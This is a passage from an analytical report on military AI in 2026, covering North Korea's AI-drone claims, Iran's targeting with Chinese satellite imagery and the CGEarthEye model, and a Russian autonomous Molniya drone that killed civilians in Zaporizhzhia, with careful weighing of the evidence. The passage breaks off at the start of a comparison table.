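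In July 2023 Kim Jong Un showed Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, two much larger drones. The Saetbyol-4 has a wingspan of about 35 metres and looks like the American Global Hawk. The Saetbyol-9, at about 20 metres, looks like the Reaper and carries missiles. 38 North counted at least two Saetbyol-4s and six Saetbyol-9s from serial numbers and television pictures. CSIS examined a satellite image from February 2026 and judged in *North Korean UAVs at Panghyon* (2026) that neither drone carries equipment as advanced as the American aircraft. Iran's copy of the captured RQ-170 had the same weakness.

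The small attack drones came a year later. The table draws on reports by the state news agency, KCNA, as relayed by 38 North, Eichner's *Inspired by Israel?* (2026) and AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026).

| Date | What state media reported | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | First public test of attack drones | One type like Israel's Harop, another like Russia's Lancet |
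| November 2024 | Kim orders "full-scale mass production" | A small propeller drone attacking a car |
| March 2025 | Test of attack drones equipped with AI | An attack drone and a quadcopter, each against a tank |
| September 2025 | Test of the Kumsong attack drones; Kim calls drone technology and AI a "top-priority and important task" | Still photographs only |
| September 2026 | Kim tours arms factories and orders more AI in weapons and more automation | Dozens of Harop-like drones on a factory floor |
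| October 2026 | First exhibition devoted to drones | Attacks on mock South Korean and American vehicles |

Defence Blog's *North Korea accelerates AI drone push* found no new airframes among the drones shown in March 2025, only a new emphasis on AI in the state's messages. Engineers can add a camera and a computer without altering an airframe, so the AI claim could still be true, but the pictures provide no evidence for it.

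Kim then extended his claims and plans for AI to more of the armed forces. In autumn 2025 he promised to make AI and unmanned weapons a central part of military modernisation and linked this to great-power status, according to Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*. At a ceremony on 18 February 2026 the army received 50 launchers for 600 mm rockets, and Kim said they used AI and a compound targeting system (Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026*). That could mean anything from software that plans a salvo to ordinary guidance that combines satellite signals with motion sensors. Soon afterwards a congress of the ruling party adopted a plan for every service to modernise its forces and battle plans with AI, according to QOSHE's *North Korea’s Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026).

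An exercise in March 2026 gave a better idea of how the army means to use drones. *South Korea's Drone Security* (Yang 2026), a paper for the Asan Institute in Seoul, reports that attack drones struck first, anti-tank missiles followed, and tanks advanced last. Yang sees this as a break with Soviet-style doctrine, in which artillery strikes first. But on the factory tour that September, Kim said that artillery should have the "most concentrated and destructive" offensive power, and the sites he visited apparently made rocket launchers as well as drones. The army seems to be adding drones to its artillery rather than replacing it, which would require less of the reorganisation that Horowitz considers hard.

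Kim opened the drone exhibition on 29 October 2026 at Wonsan-Kalma, a seaside resort. South Korea's Unification Ministry said it was the North's first exhibition devoted only to drones, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026). The exhibits, old and new, ranged from large reconnaissance aircraft to racks of small attack drones, some similar to the Switchblade 600, an American anti-tank drone. *Highlights From North Korea's Drone-A-Palooza* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) calls one exhibit, a tailless stealth aircraft, "very aspirational". Mock-ups of South Korean K9 howitzers, Abrams-type tanks and radar vehicles served as targets.

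In his speech, Kim called "absolute superiority" in drone technology "an indispensable option", according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader attends drone technology exhibition* (2026). He also said that putting high-level AI into unmanned weapons should be a top priority. KCNA mentioned steps to expand the technology quickly but did not specify them. South Korea's military independently detected about ten short-range ballistic missiles that day, when the North was also firing its 600 mm rockets. But no outside body has confirmed what the drones did.

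### What Russia has given in return

Combat experience is the best-documented return on the troops and shells that North Korea has sent to Russia. South Korean intelligence estimates that it has sent more than 16,000 personnel since October 2024. Pyongyang has acknowledged heavy losses, and ISDP (2026), a Stockholm policy institute, reports that a memorial Kim opened in April 2026 lists more than 2,200 dead. Soldiers who fought in Kursk, in western Russia, certainly met large numbers of drones.

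There is moderate evidence of what the North Korean troops learned. According to 38 North's *Drones and Operational Shift* (2026), their units split into smaller groups, improved their camouflage and began using shotguns against drones after jammers worked poorly. The article relies partly on Ukrainian reports and hedges most of its inferences. It notes that the troops were infantry and special forces, and that there were no reports of artillery, aviation or supply units in combat. Infantrymen who survive drone attacks can teach others to hide and shoot back, but they do not necessarily learn to fly drones, and they learn nothing about programming them.

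The evidence that Russia is teaching North Korea to make Shahed-type drones is weaker. Yang writes that more than 10,000 North Korean workers are "reportedly" supporting drone production in Russia and gaining industrial know-how there, but does not name the factories or the source of the number. If the workers are at the Geran plants, they would learn to mould airframes and assemble parts in bulk, which would help North Korea mass-produce drones. Yang also mentions North Korean attack drones with a reported range of more than 1,000 km, which is within the range of the Shahed family. Nobody has published leaked documents like those on Iran's deal with Russia, or evidence from wreckage that would show a shared design.

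North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian technical upgrades made them more accurate and less likely to fail in flight, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026*. Similar help with drones is therefore plausible. The agreement that Putin and Kim signed on 19 June 2024 also covers cooperation on AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, but that provision is weak evidence that Russia has handed over guidance software or battlefield footage.

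### Testing the claims of AI

The U.S. Army's December 2025 paper describes North Korea as being in its AI "infancy" and judges Kim Jong Un's AI announcements to be "probably mostly for propaganda purposes". That judgement is sensible, but the paper offers little support for it. Its only source on the North's AI weapons is Hyuk Kim's January 2024 study, published seven months before the first attack-drone test.

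The photographs show that the drones leave their launchers, roughly how big they are and what they are aimed at, but not whether they use AI. In September 2025, 38 North noted that state media had never broadcast video of the small attack drones, though it had shown the two large ones flying. State media typically shows a picture of a drone near a vehicle, then one of a large explosion, but not the damage. At least one target vehicle was partly wooden. A drone can hit a parked mock-up without AI, either with a pilot steering by video or by flying to coordinates entered before launch.

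Continuous video of a drone following a swerving vehicle after losing its radio link would be better evidence of autonomous guidance, but viewers would have to trust KCNA that the link was off. Even the Lancet's many combat videos left analysts unsure whether a pilot or software was steering.

A recovered drone would provide more evidence of whether it uses AI. As with the V2U, investigators could look for a camera, a processor able to run recognition software and a model stored in memory. Conflict Armament Research was able to study a North Korean missile because Russia had fired it at Kharkiv. There is no public record of anyone recovering one of the new attack drones, and the U.S. Army paper found no evidence that Pyongyang had offered Russia weapons with AI.

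Events since December 2025 strengthen the case that the drones themselves are real. The rows of aircraft in the factory photographs are consistent with commercial satellite images that 38 North analysed a year earlier, which showed seven new hangars at Panghyon airfield, the programme's main base, and a new 225-metre production hall at a nearby aircraft plant. South Korea's defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, told a parliamentary budget committee on 11 November 2026 that the South still had the stronger conventional forces but that the North was closing the gap in science and technology (Park (2026), in *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*). Kang was asking for money and so had reason to stress the threat, but his assessment is consistent with the construction.

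The evidence for AI has grown much less than the evidence for drones. The South Korean institute's follow-up suggests that suitable chips are in use, but it is based on research papers, and no one outside North Korea has examined a weapon. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes some of the military work as being at an early stage, and Yang doubts that the North can soon field sophisticated drones that attack on their own. The Army's judgement therefore still holds for the AI announcements, though it would be wrong about the drones.

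The claim's plausibility depends on what "AI" means. Russia's Molniya drone uses a hobby computer to lock on to a target that a pilot has chosen, and North Korean researchers have published on visual tracking for years. They could probably build a basic lock-on system, and may have done so. A drone that finds its own targets among trees, decoys and civilian traffic is far harder to build, and nothing public suggests that North Korea has one.

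### Pace, and the cost of isolation

Judged by dates alone, North Korea has moved faster than Iran. It went from a first public test to rows of drones in a factory in 25 months, while almost five years separated the first picture of Iran's delta-winged Touphan from the attack on Abqaiq. Russia, with Iranian drawings and parts, needed less than a year to start its own production. North Korea's AI announcements have come soon after Russian use of the technology. The V2U's first known attack was in February 2025, a month before Kim watched his supposedly AI-equipped drones. But the Iranian and Russian dates mark weapons that hit real targets, while North Korea's mark events staged for its leader. Its engineers have not had the frequent battlefield failures that pushed Russia to change its antennas every few months.

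Electricity is a smaller obstacle to AI training than North Korea's power shortages suggest. Ten hours of training on a GTX 980 uses about as much electricity as a few loads of washing. A run like the one DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, with 2,048 chips in 256 servers drawing about 10 kilowatts each, would need about 2.6 megawatts, which a small hydroelectric station can supply. Keeping that supply steady for two months would be harder, but North Korea would first have to obtain the chips.

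The supply of components matters more as drone production grows. North Korea can get foreign electronics, which it already uses in its missiles, and 10,000 Nvidia Jetson kits at the public price of $399 each would cost only about $4 million. But orders on that scale would need a dependable supplier in China or Russia, and North Korea would have to adapt its software whenever the supplier sent a different board.

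Training data may be the hardest thing to replace. Russia films Ukrainian vehicles every day, but North Korea has no such footage of South Korean forces. Russian footage from Ukraine would help it recognise Abrams tanks, which Ukraine has used since 2023. It would help less with the K9 howitzer, which Ukraine does not have, although Ukraine's Polish Krabs use the same chassis. A model trained on mock-ups may learn features that real vehicles lack, and one trained on footage of Ukrainian fields may do badly in Korea's wooded hills. North Korea also has little satellite imagery of its own. Yang (2025), in *북한의 2025년 군사활동 평가*, an assessment of the North's military activity that year, notes that the country failed to complete a planned network of four reconnaissance satellites and so could not choose targets independently.

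North Korean engineers working abroad partly make up for the country's isolation. 38 North's February 2026 article describes a worker under a false identity who interviewed with an AI company in the United States and drew interest from about 20 others the same day, all for jobs in AI. The account of the interview comes from one investigator's unpublished notes. Some of these overseas workers have permission to steal their employers' technology, and the article reports that the military intelligence service is setting up AI research units near the universities that train them. Experience with commercial software would help them adapt published models, but it would not teach them to keep a diving drone on target under jamming, which Russian developers learned by losing thousands of drones.

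## 2026: Iran's war and the satellite images read by Chinese AI

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at its Gulf neighbours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a CNN tally of 16 damaged American installations and research reported by NBC that listed 100 targets at 11 bases. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but on 11 July Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* that Trump considered the ceasefire finished. The two sides still exchange strikes, though less intensely than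 in the spring. According to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled by early December, the United States said it was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz and continued to attack ships there.

### Finding targets that move

The locations of American bases in the Gulf are public, but the aircraft, missile batteries and mobile radars on them move, so a planner needs recent images sharp enough to show them. The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), which republishes a Financial Times investigation, reports that the best military satellite the IRGC's Aerospace Force had before 2024, the Noor-3, had a resolution of about 5 metres per pixel, according to Iranian claims. At that resolution, a KC-135, the main American refuelling aircraft, is about 41 metres long and would span eight pixels, while a missile launcher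 on a ten-metre trailer would span two. At half a metre per pixel, the aircraft would span about 80 pixels and the launcher 20, which is enough to recognise both.

Iran did have one sharper satellite, the Khayyam, which Russia built and launched for it in 2022. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* estimates from published images that the satellite resolves about 0.7 metres. The article says Russia probably operates it, which would mean Iran couldn't direct the camera itself. It also says Iran could receive the pictures directly only until strikes destroyed the receiving stations.

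### The satellite the IRGC bought

In September 2024 the Aerospace Force, which runs Iran's missiles and drones, agreed to pay about 250 million yuan ($36.6 million) for control of the Chinese satellite TEE-01B, according to leaked Iranian military documents that the Financial Times obtained. The satellite has a resolution of about half a metre. The price included the rocket, technical support and data services. Emposat, a Beijing company, supplied software and access to its ground stations in several regions, so Iranian officers could send commands and collect images from anywhere. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, pointed out that Israel and the United States could bomb Iran's own ground stations but could not easily hit a Chinese one in another country.

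Reports differ on whose satellite it was. The Financial Times says The Earth Eye Co, a Beijing firm, built and launched it, and The Maritime Executive (2026) repeats this. *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that places the satellite in the Jilin-1 network, which belongs to another company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology. The fullest account comes from Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company that checked corporate filings and launch records. It found that Earth Eye, an export broker, commissioned the satellite, Chang Guang built it, and the rocket company Galactic Energy launched it on 6 June 2024. Earth Eye hands over satellites to foreign buyers after they reach orbit, which explains why reports name both companies.

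Kharon's version also fits the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (8 May 2026), which accuses Earth Eye of providing satellite images to Iran during the war and Chang Guang of collecting images of American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests. If both charges are right, Iran could direct one satellite itself and request images from Chang Guang's fleet. The fleet may have been more useful, because a single satellite in low orbit passes over a given base at a useful angle only about once a day. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng et al., 2025), a paper by Chang Guang's own staff, puts the fleet's capacity at 38 to 40 visits a day to any place on Earth, or one about every 37 minutes. A Shahed needs at least two and a half hours to fly the roughly 600 km from Iran's coast to Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, so aircraft in an image from the previous day may be gone when the drone arrives.

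According to the leaked logs, TEE-01B photographed Prince Sultan Air Base on 13, 14 and 15 March. An Iranian attack damaged five American refuelling aircraft there, and Trump confirmed on 14 March that Iran had hit planes at the base. *The War Above the War*, Kasapoglu's report for the Hudson Institute, dates the attack to 13 March. If that is right, the second and third images came after the strike and could only have served to check the damage, while the first could have come before or after it. The satellite also photographed an air base in Jordan, the area around the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain and the airport at Erbil in Iraq around the time of attacks that the IRGC claimed. It photographed civilian sites too, including a container port and a desalination plant in the United Arab Emirates.

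To check the documents, the Financial Times compared the logs with satellite images and the satellite's orbit. This was useful because a forger would have had to get the overflight times right. China's foreign ministry denied the report, according to Stephen N R, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called it "speculative and insinuative disinformation". Earth Eye and Emposat did not reply to the newspaper.

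### MizarVision's labelled pictures

MizarVision, a Hangzhou company founded in 2021, buys or collects images from satellites it does not own and runs recognition software that marks each aircraft or missile battery and names its type. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, collected February press reports that the company's pictures showed 11 American F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says the company also published breakdowns of the aircraft gathering in Saudi Arabia and Qatar and tracked two American carrier groups on their way to the region.

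On 5 April the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that US Defense Intelligence Agency officials believed the IRGC was using MizarVision's data to target American bases. Khomenko's *China’s AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns* relays the assessment for a Ukrainian outlet. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) adds that automatic labels let operators identify equipment in minutes instead of hours. The agency has not published its evidence. A month later the State Department sanctioned MizarVision for assisting Iran, but the only conduct it described was publishing open-source images of American activity. If the department could have proved that the company also supplied the IRGC privately, it would have had good reason to say so.

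Iranian planners could see the pictures on social media without a private delivery. American officials disagreed about how much the pictures helped them. Some doubted the firms' marketing claims, and analysts noted that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had apparently surprised Beijing, although MizarVision says it tracked the preparations months in advance. MizarVision does not name its image sources. Two American satellite operators, Vantor and Planet Labs, denied supplying it, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute understood that it bought many images from the operators of Jilin-1. Chang Guang may therefore have supplied the pictures behind MizarVision's posts as well as those that Iran requested.

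### Chang Guang's image model

On 3 December 2026 CNBC reported that Chang Guang had used Nvidia chips to train an AI model that reads satellite images. Tesari, a private intelligence firm, had found the documents, according to Israel National News' *Nvidia chips linked to Iranian satellite intelligence targeting US forces* (2026). The best source on the model, CGEarthEye, is Chang Guang's own paper of July 2025, which does not mention the broker Earth Eye despite the model's name.

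Yi and colleagues first assembled about 15 million unlabelled images with a resolution of 0.75 metres, roughly half of them of places outside China. Training used two copies of the same network, called the teacher and the student. The teacher received a large part of an image, and the student received a small crop of it or a version with patches hidden. The program adjusted the student until its description matched the teacher's. For about two million places in China, the student also received pictures from different seasons, which trained it to ignore changes such as bare fields in winter. After training, the network could convert any satellite image into numbers that capture its shapes and textures. To find a particular object, engineers attach a small detector and train it on labelled examples, often without changing the main network.

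The training ran on 16 Nvidia A800s, data-centre chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each can do about 312 trillion calculations a second, so together they reach

16 × 312 trillion ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

If the chips achieved 35 percent of that speed, a month of training would take

0.35 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 4.5 × 10²¹ calculations.

Yi and colleagues report that the whole experiment took 150 days, which works out to about 2.3 × 10²² calculations. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, about 22,000 times as many. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the 150 days would cost about $115,000, roughly the price of four Shahed drones. SkySense, a rival Chinese model, used more than 640 comparable chips and scored higher on two of the paper's three tests of outlining objects, by 1.4 points and about half a point.

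CGEarthEye has only a modest advantage over free software. In a district of Shenzhen with 253 construction cranes, a detector built on it found about 209 and raised 12 false alarms. A detector based on YOLOv8 found about 189 and raised about 24 false alarms. YOLOv8 belongs to the same freely available family as the software that the Russian V2U drone reportedly runs. A planner looking for aircraft could probably have got most of the benefit from YOLO and a set of labelled pictures.

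The paper does not mention recognising weapons, but its introduction lists national security surveillance among the uses of Chang Guang's satellites. One of the paper's public test sets, DIOR, includes aeroplanes, ships and vehicles among 20 kinds of object, so the model can learn to find aircraft. Engineers would need labelled military images to teach it to distinguish a refuelling aircraft from an airliner, or a Patriot battery from a row of lorries, and Chang Guang could certainly collect them.

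The model needs very little hardware. On one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, the smaller of the two versions timed in the paper searched about 23,400 square kilometres an hour for objects, and the largest version searched about 5,600. Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates together cover about 114,000 square kilometres, so one card could search all four in about five hours with the smaller version. This speed would help most in finding units that have left their bases to hide. It would help less with the bases themselves, because a few analysts can inspect 16 known sites by eye in a day.

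### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia told CNBC that it had shipped its chips to Chinese customers in line with American rules and had stopped selling the A800 in 2023. Anadolu's *Nvidia çiplerinin İran'ın ABD üslerine saldırılarıyla ilişkilendirilen uydu sisteminde kullanıldığı iddiası* (2026) reports that Nvidia also said the rules allowed commercial sales of the chip in China during parts of 2022 and 2023 but barred exports to military customers. CNBC could not establish when Chang Guang got its chips.

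The paper shows roughly when the chips were used, but not when they were bought. Its training images include every quarter of 2023, so full training can hardly have started before the end of that year. By then Nvidia had stopped selling the A800, and the United States had sanctioned Chang Guang, on 12 December 2023, over images that helped Russian forces in Ukraine. Chang Guang could have bought the chips legally before that and trained the model afterwards, and export licensing can't control chips that have already been delivered. Answering senators' questions on the day of the report, Jensen Huang said that "knowing the end users is a very complicated problem."

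Data would have been a larger obstacle for Iran than computing power. A few dozen data-centre chips would be enough to repeat the training, and the $115 million Iran announced for AI research would buy far more. But Iran has no satellite fleet that can photograph the whole world at 0.75-metre resolution. Yi and colleagues promised to publish the trained model, which would let anyone adapt it without repeating the work.

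### How much the evidence connects

Some news reports combine the separate findings into a single chain from Nvidia to an Iranian strike. Anadolu relays an allegation that Iran used CGEarthEye in its attacks, and Israel National News writes that Nvidia's chips went into technology that helped Iran identify targets. Stephen N R, also summarising CNBC, writes more cautiously that it remained unclear whether the model had analysed any of the images linked to the attacks. No report found so far shows that the model picked a target.

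| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The IRGC bought control of TEE-01B | Leaked contract, launch records, US sanctions on the broker | Well documented, though Beijing denies it |
| The satellite photographed bases around the time of strikes | Leaked logs that the Financial Times checked against the orbit | Well documented |
| The images decided where Iran aimed | Timing, and the judgement of outside experts | Probable for some strikes, not shown for any one |
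| The IRGC used MizarVision's labelled pictures | Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, through an unnamed source | Plausible, without published proof |
| Chang Guang trained CGEarthEye on Nvidia chips | The company's own paper | Documented |
| CGEarthEye read the images behind a strike | None published | Inference from the company's other dealings with Iran |

Other sources could also have guided Iran's aim. Lamson mentions Russian satellite images and Iranian agents around the region who watch American bases. The Washington Post reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting information, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that adversaries were providing intelligence "that they shouldn't". When several sources cover the same base, an outsider cannot tell from the damage which one the planner used.

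### What Iran's own weapons needed

Kasapoglu argues that foreign satellite data, and probably AI, guided Iran's strikes, because by March Iran was launching less but choosing more valuable targets: radars, refuelling aircraft, satellite terminals and command posts. This is evidence of better target selection, but a force that is losing launchers would save its remaining weapons for the best targets even without new intelligence. Some of the targets were also easy to find. The AN/FPS-132, an early-warning radar in Qatar, is fixed and the size of a building, so planners could have used pictures that were years old. Strikes on parked aircraft are better evidence that Iran had recent images, because aircraft move. Iran reportedly damaged an E-3, a radar aircraft, at Prince Sultan on 27 March, two weeks after the attack on the refuelling aircraft.

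None of these strikes required AI inside the weapon. Parked aircraft, radars and satellite terminals stay still long enough for a drone or missile to hit them by flying to stored coordinates, as the basic Shahed was built to do. The Financial Times reports that Iran shot down an American F-15 with a shoulder-fired missile, a type that homes in on heat after a soldier aims it. Mines and false satellite-navigation signals also work without trained AI models. The Space Review cites a count of 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz that suffered navigation interference between 28 February and 30 April.

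The list of targets therefore gives little support to the US Army's claim that the IRGC has built AI into its weapons, though the claim could still be true. A seeker that matches the camera image to a stored picture would help a missile hit a particular aircraft under jamming, but the result on the ground would look the same as one from a good satellite fix.

Wreckage is better evidence than damage of whether Iran fields Shaheds with cameras and Jetson modules. Those found in Ukraine prove little about Iran, because Russia fired them and its own engineers had worked on them. Investigators would need to find the same parts in a drone that Iran had launched, along with evidence of where it was assembled, since Iran has reportedly also used Russian-made drones. They would then need to read the software to learn what the module did.

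Cheap weapons without such equipment did considerable harm. The Space Review cites an estimate of $800 million in damage in the first two weeks. Qatar paid $1.1 billion for its AN/FPS-132 radar, and Kasapoglu puts the drones that damaged it at $20,000 to $60,000 each. Iran damaged at least one face of the radar but did not destroy it. If the repair costs a tenth of the purchase price, Iran could have fired more than 1,800 of the $60,000 drones for the same money. The American military disputes that the damage was extensive but gave no specifics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that US intelligence judged military facilities across Iran to be "partially or fully operational" again, despite the administration's claims to have crippled Iran's forces.

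A comparison with the American campaign suggests why Iran could do without much AI. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications for forces that were hitting hundreds of targets a day. Iran had fewer weapons and needed to find perhaps a few dozen valuable objects at bases whose locations it already knew, so the quality of its images mattered more than how fast it could analyze them.

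### Renting what a state cannot build

In August 2024, Khamenei called for mastering AI and not merely using it. Within weeks, the IRGC signed a contract for a satellite that others had built, launched and linked to ground stations. It cost $36.6 million, the price of about 1,200 Shahed drones at $30,000 each. Developing a satellite industry able to make a camera with half-metre resolution would have taken decades and cost billions more.

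Buying a service also avoids much of the difficulty that Andrea and Mauro Gilli describe in copying advanced weapons. The supplier's engineers have the necessary experience, and the customer only has to learn how to request images and pass coordinates to a launch crew. In November the Washington Post reported that Iran had taken the same approach with Starlink, the American satellite internet service, using it in operations against American forces. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, strongly denies this.

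Controls on goods do little to stop Iran from using Chinese AI to read satellite images. Modules have to cross a border and leave parts in the wreckage, but a list of coordinates can arrive by email. If a Chinese company runs the recognition model on its own servers, an inspector who takes an Iranian missile apart will find no trace of it. Washington can sanction the supplier, and the State Department has invoked the restored UN measures, which also forbid services connected with certain arms, but China does not recognise those measures.

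The Western company Vantor limits sales of satellite images of areas where American and allied forces are fighting. But China has more than 640 commercial observation satellites, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. One critic in the article said that the Iranians were still getting the data while the public was losing access to it. With fewer independent images, outsiders also find it harder to check what Iran has hit.

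Iran is vulnerable because the Chinese government could probably end such a service if it wanted to. A former Western intelligence official told the Financial Times that no Chinese company could launch a satellite without official approval, and Kharon reports that since 2025 Beijing has required commercial operators to report their facilities' data and status to the central authorities. American pressure on the companies alone has been less effective. Chang Guang dropped its plan to list its shares in December 2024, citing sanctions and losses, but revived it in January 2026 with about $70 million from state-linked investors. The new sanctions in May did not stop the plan. Galactic Energy, which launched TEE-01B, was not under US sanctions when Kharon published its review that month.

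## July 2026: A Russian drone that chose its own target

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. That day, the regional governor reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, but did not mention AI in the statement, which was relayed in prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*.

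On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). It identifies the drone as a Molniya, a cheap winged type made of foam and plywood. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team told the newspaper that no pilot had guided it.

### What went wrong in flight

Operators entered a particular petrol station as the destination, and the software was to choose the exact point of impact by itself once the drone was near. The Ukrainian side believes that Russian developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks and that the drone was "most likely" heading for the tanks at the station. The Insider writes that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there.

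A drone that steers by camera toward an object does not automatically avoid obstacles in its way. If a tank sits 20 metres behind a building six metres high, the drone must descend at more than about 17 degrees to clear the roof and reach the tank. Swerving late is also hard, because at 100 km/h and a 45-degree bank, a winged drone travels about 40 metres while it shifts ten metres sideways. These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has published the drone's path, and wind or a navigation error could also explain the crash.

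Nothing published suggests that the drone's software mistook a civilian for a soldier on 6 July, which is the usual fear about autonomous weapons. Before launch, people chose a petrol station as the destination and propane tanks as the type of target, and both choices endangered civilians. If the drone had worked as designed, it might have killed more people by igniting the gas. It hit a wall instead, so the crash does not show whether its recognition software had found a tank. But the drone had no pilot who could have steered clear of the building or called off the attack after seeing people on the video.

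Russia could already attack petrol stations without AI. The oil company Ukrnafta (2026) counted more than 30 of its stations destroyed in the first seven months of the year. It also reported that an attack on a station in the Dnipropetrovsk region killed three people, including an eight-year-old boy. Air-defence officials in Zaporizhzhia told Kramer that Russia was testing its autonomous drones on pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. The reasons remain unclear, but propane tanks may make easy test targets because they stand still and look much alike.

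### The evidence from the wreckage

Ukrainian specialists had been expecting such a drone. They date the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). Interceptor drones first brought down AI-equipped Molniyas there in late June. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that, according to preliminary data, Russia's 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade operated the drones, and that the Russians typically launch up to ten of them at various times of day.

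On 1 July Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, said a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had attacked an important site. Internetua's *Це поганий знак* (2026) reports that he called it "a bad sign". Two days later he warned that Russia was using such drones in large numbers over the city. Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) adds that ordinary drone detectors might not detect them. Beskrestnov published these warnings before the strike, so he cannot have made them up to explain it. But the warnings also mean that investigators expected to find an autonomous drone, which is a good reason to examine each piece of evidence separately.

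Meduza reported that the drones had no antenna for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six that attacked on 6 July transmitted a radio signal. A pilot who flies by video normally needs the drone to transmit, so radio silence makes ordinary piloting very unlikely, provided Ukrainian receivers covered the right frequencies. A fibre-optic cable would also explain the silence. 24 Канал's *Росіяни тестують аналог "Молнії" на оптоволокні з дальністю до 50 кілометрів* (2026) reported on 9 July that Russia was testing a winged drone, similar to the Molniya, that flies up to 50 km on a cable. Such a drone would leave a spool in the wreckage, but the published accounts mention none. The more serious alternative to autonomous targeting is that the drones flew to stored coordinates. New York Times reporters saw the debris of two drones, but the evidence of radio silence comes only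 from Ukrainian forces.

The reporters photographed the Jetson Orin module inside both drones and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed the identification. This is the strongest outside confirmation in the case, because Nvidia had no interest in finding its product in a Russian weapon. But Nvidia did not establish what the module did in these drones. The same module can follow a target that a pilot has marked, or only compare the ground with stored pictures. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module alone is weaker evidence than that, since Russia has also put Jetsons in drones that carry a radio modem.

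The Russians had not encrypted the module, so Ukrainian specialists could open its files. They found pictures of terrain, which the drone could match with its camera view to stay on course without satellite navigation. Tomahawk missiles navigated in a similar way to targets that people had chosen. The pictures therefore help explain how the drone reached the station, but they are not evidence that it chose its own target. Only Ukrainian specialists are known to have examined the pictures.

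Officials said the code showed which types of object the drone would recognise and attack, including propane tanks. The published version of a network such as YOLO does not recognise propane tanks, so someone must have added them deliberately. On a drone with a radio link, the software might only label objects on a pilot's screen, but without a link, software that finds tanks has little use except to steer the drone toward them. The list of objects could still be left over from another version of the drone. Ukraine has not published the code, and no outside laboratory is known to have read it.

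The case for autonomy therefore rests on both the drone's lack of a communications link and its code. Outsiders have seen some of the evidence that the link was missing, but they have not seen the code. Russian engineers could easily keep investigators from reading the code, because the Jetson Orin can encrypt its storage.

It is also uncertain which drone each finding comes from. Officials attributed the unencrypted module to the attack on 6 July, but Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The six drones were launched together and probably ran the same software, but that is an inference.

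### Whether these were the first such deaths

Bondar told Kramer that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians. An earlier CSIS report mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, the Russian drone that reportedly searches for its own targets. Both statements can be true if "documented" refers to how the drone chose its target, since casualties include the wounded and a V2U can injure people while an operator is steering it. At Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, for example, an operator may have redirected the drones by phone modem. The drones at Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no link.

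If "documented" means only that the drone carried such a system, Bondar's claim is harder to defend, because the V2U had a Jetson and recognition software more than a year earlier. It is safer to say that these are the first civilian deaths for which investigators have published a case that a Russian drone picked its own target. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) goes further, saying experts believe these are the first deaths of any kind, including soldiers', that Russia has caused without a human in the loop. Nobody could know that, because a forensic team would probably not have investigated if a V2U had killed a soldier in a trench.

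### Testing other claims

A claim that a drone chose its own target depends on whether a person could have communicated with it in flight, whether it carried software that could select a target nobody had marked, and whether that software controlled the steering. It also matters who, besides the party making the claim, has examined the evidence.

| Claim | Could an operator reach it? | Evidence that it could choose a target | Checks from outside |
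|---|---|---|---|
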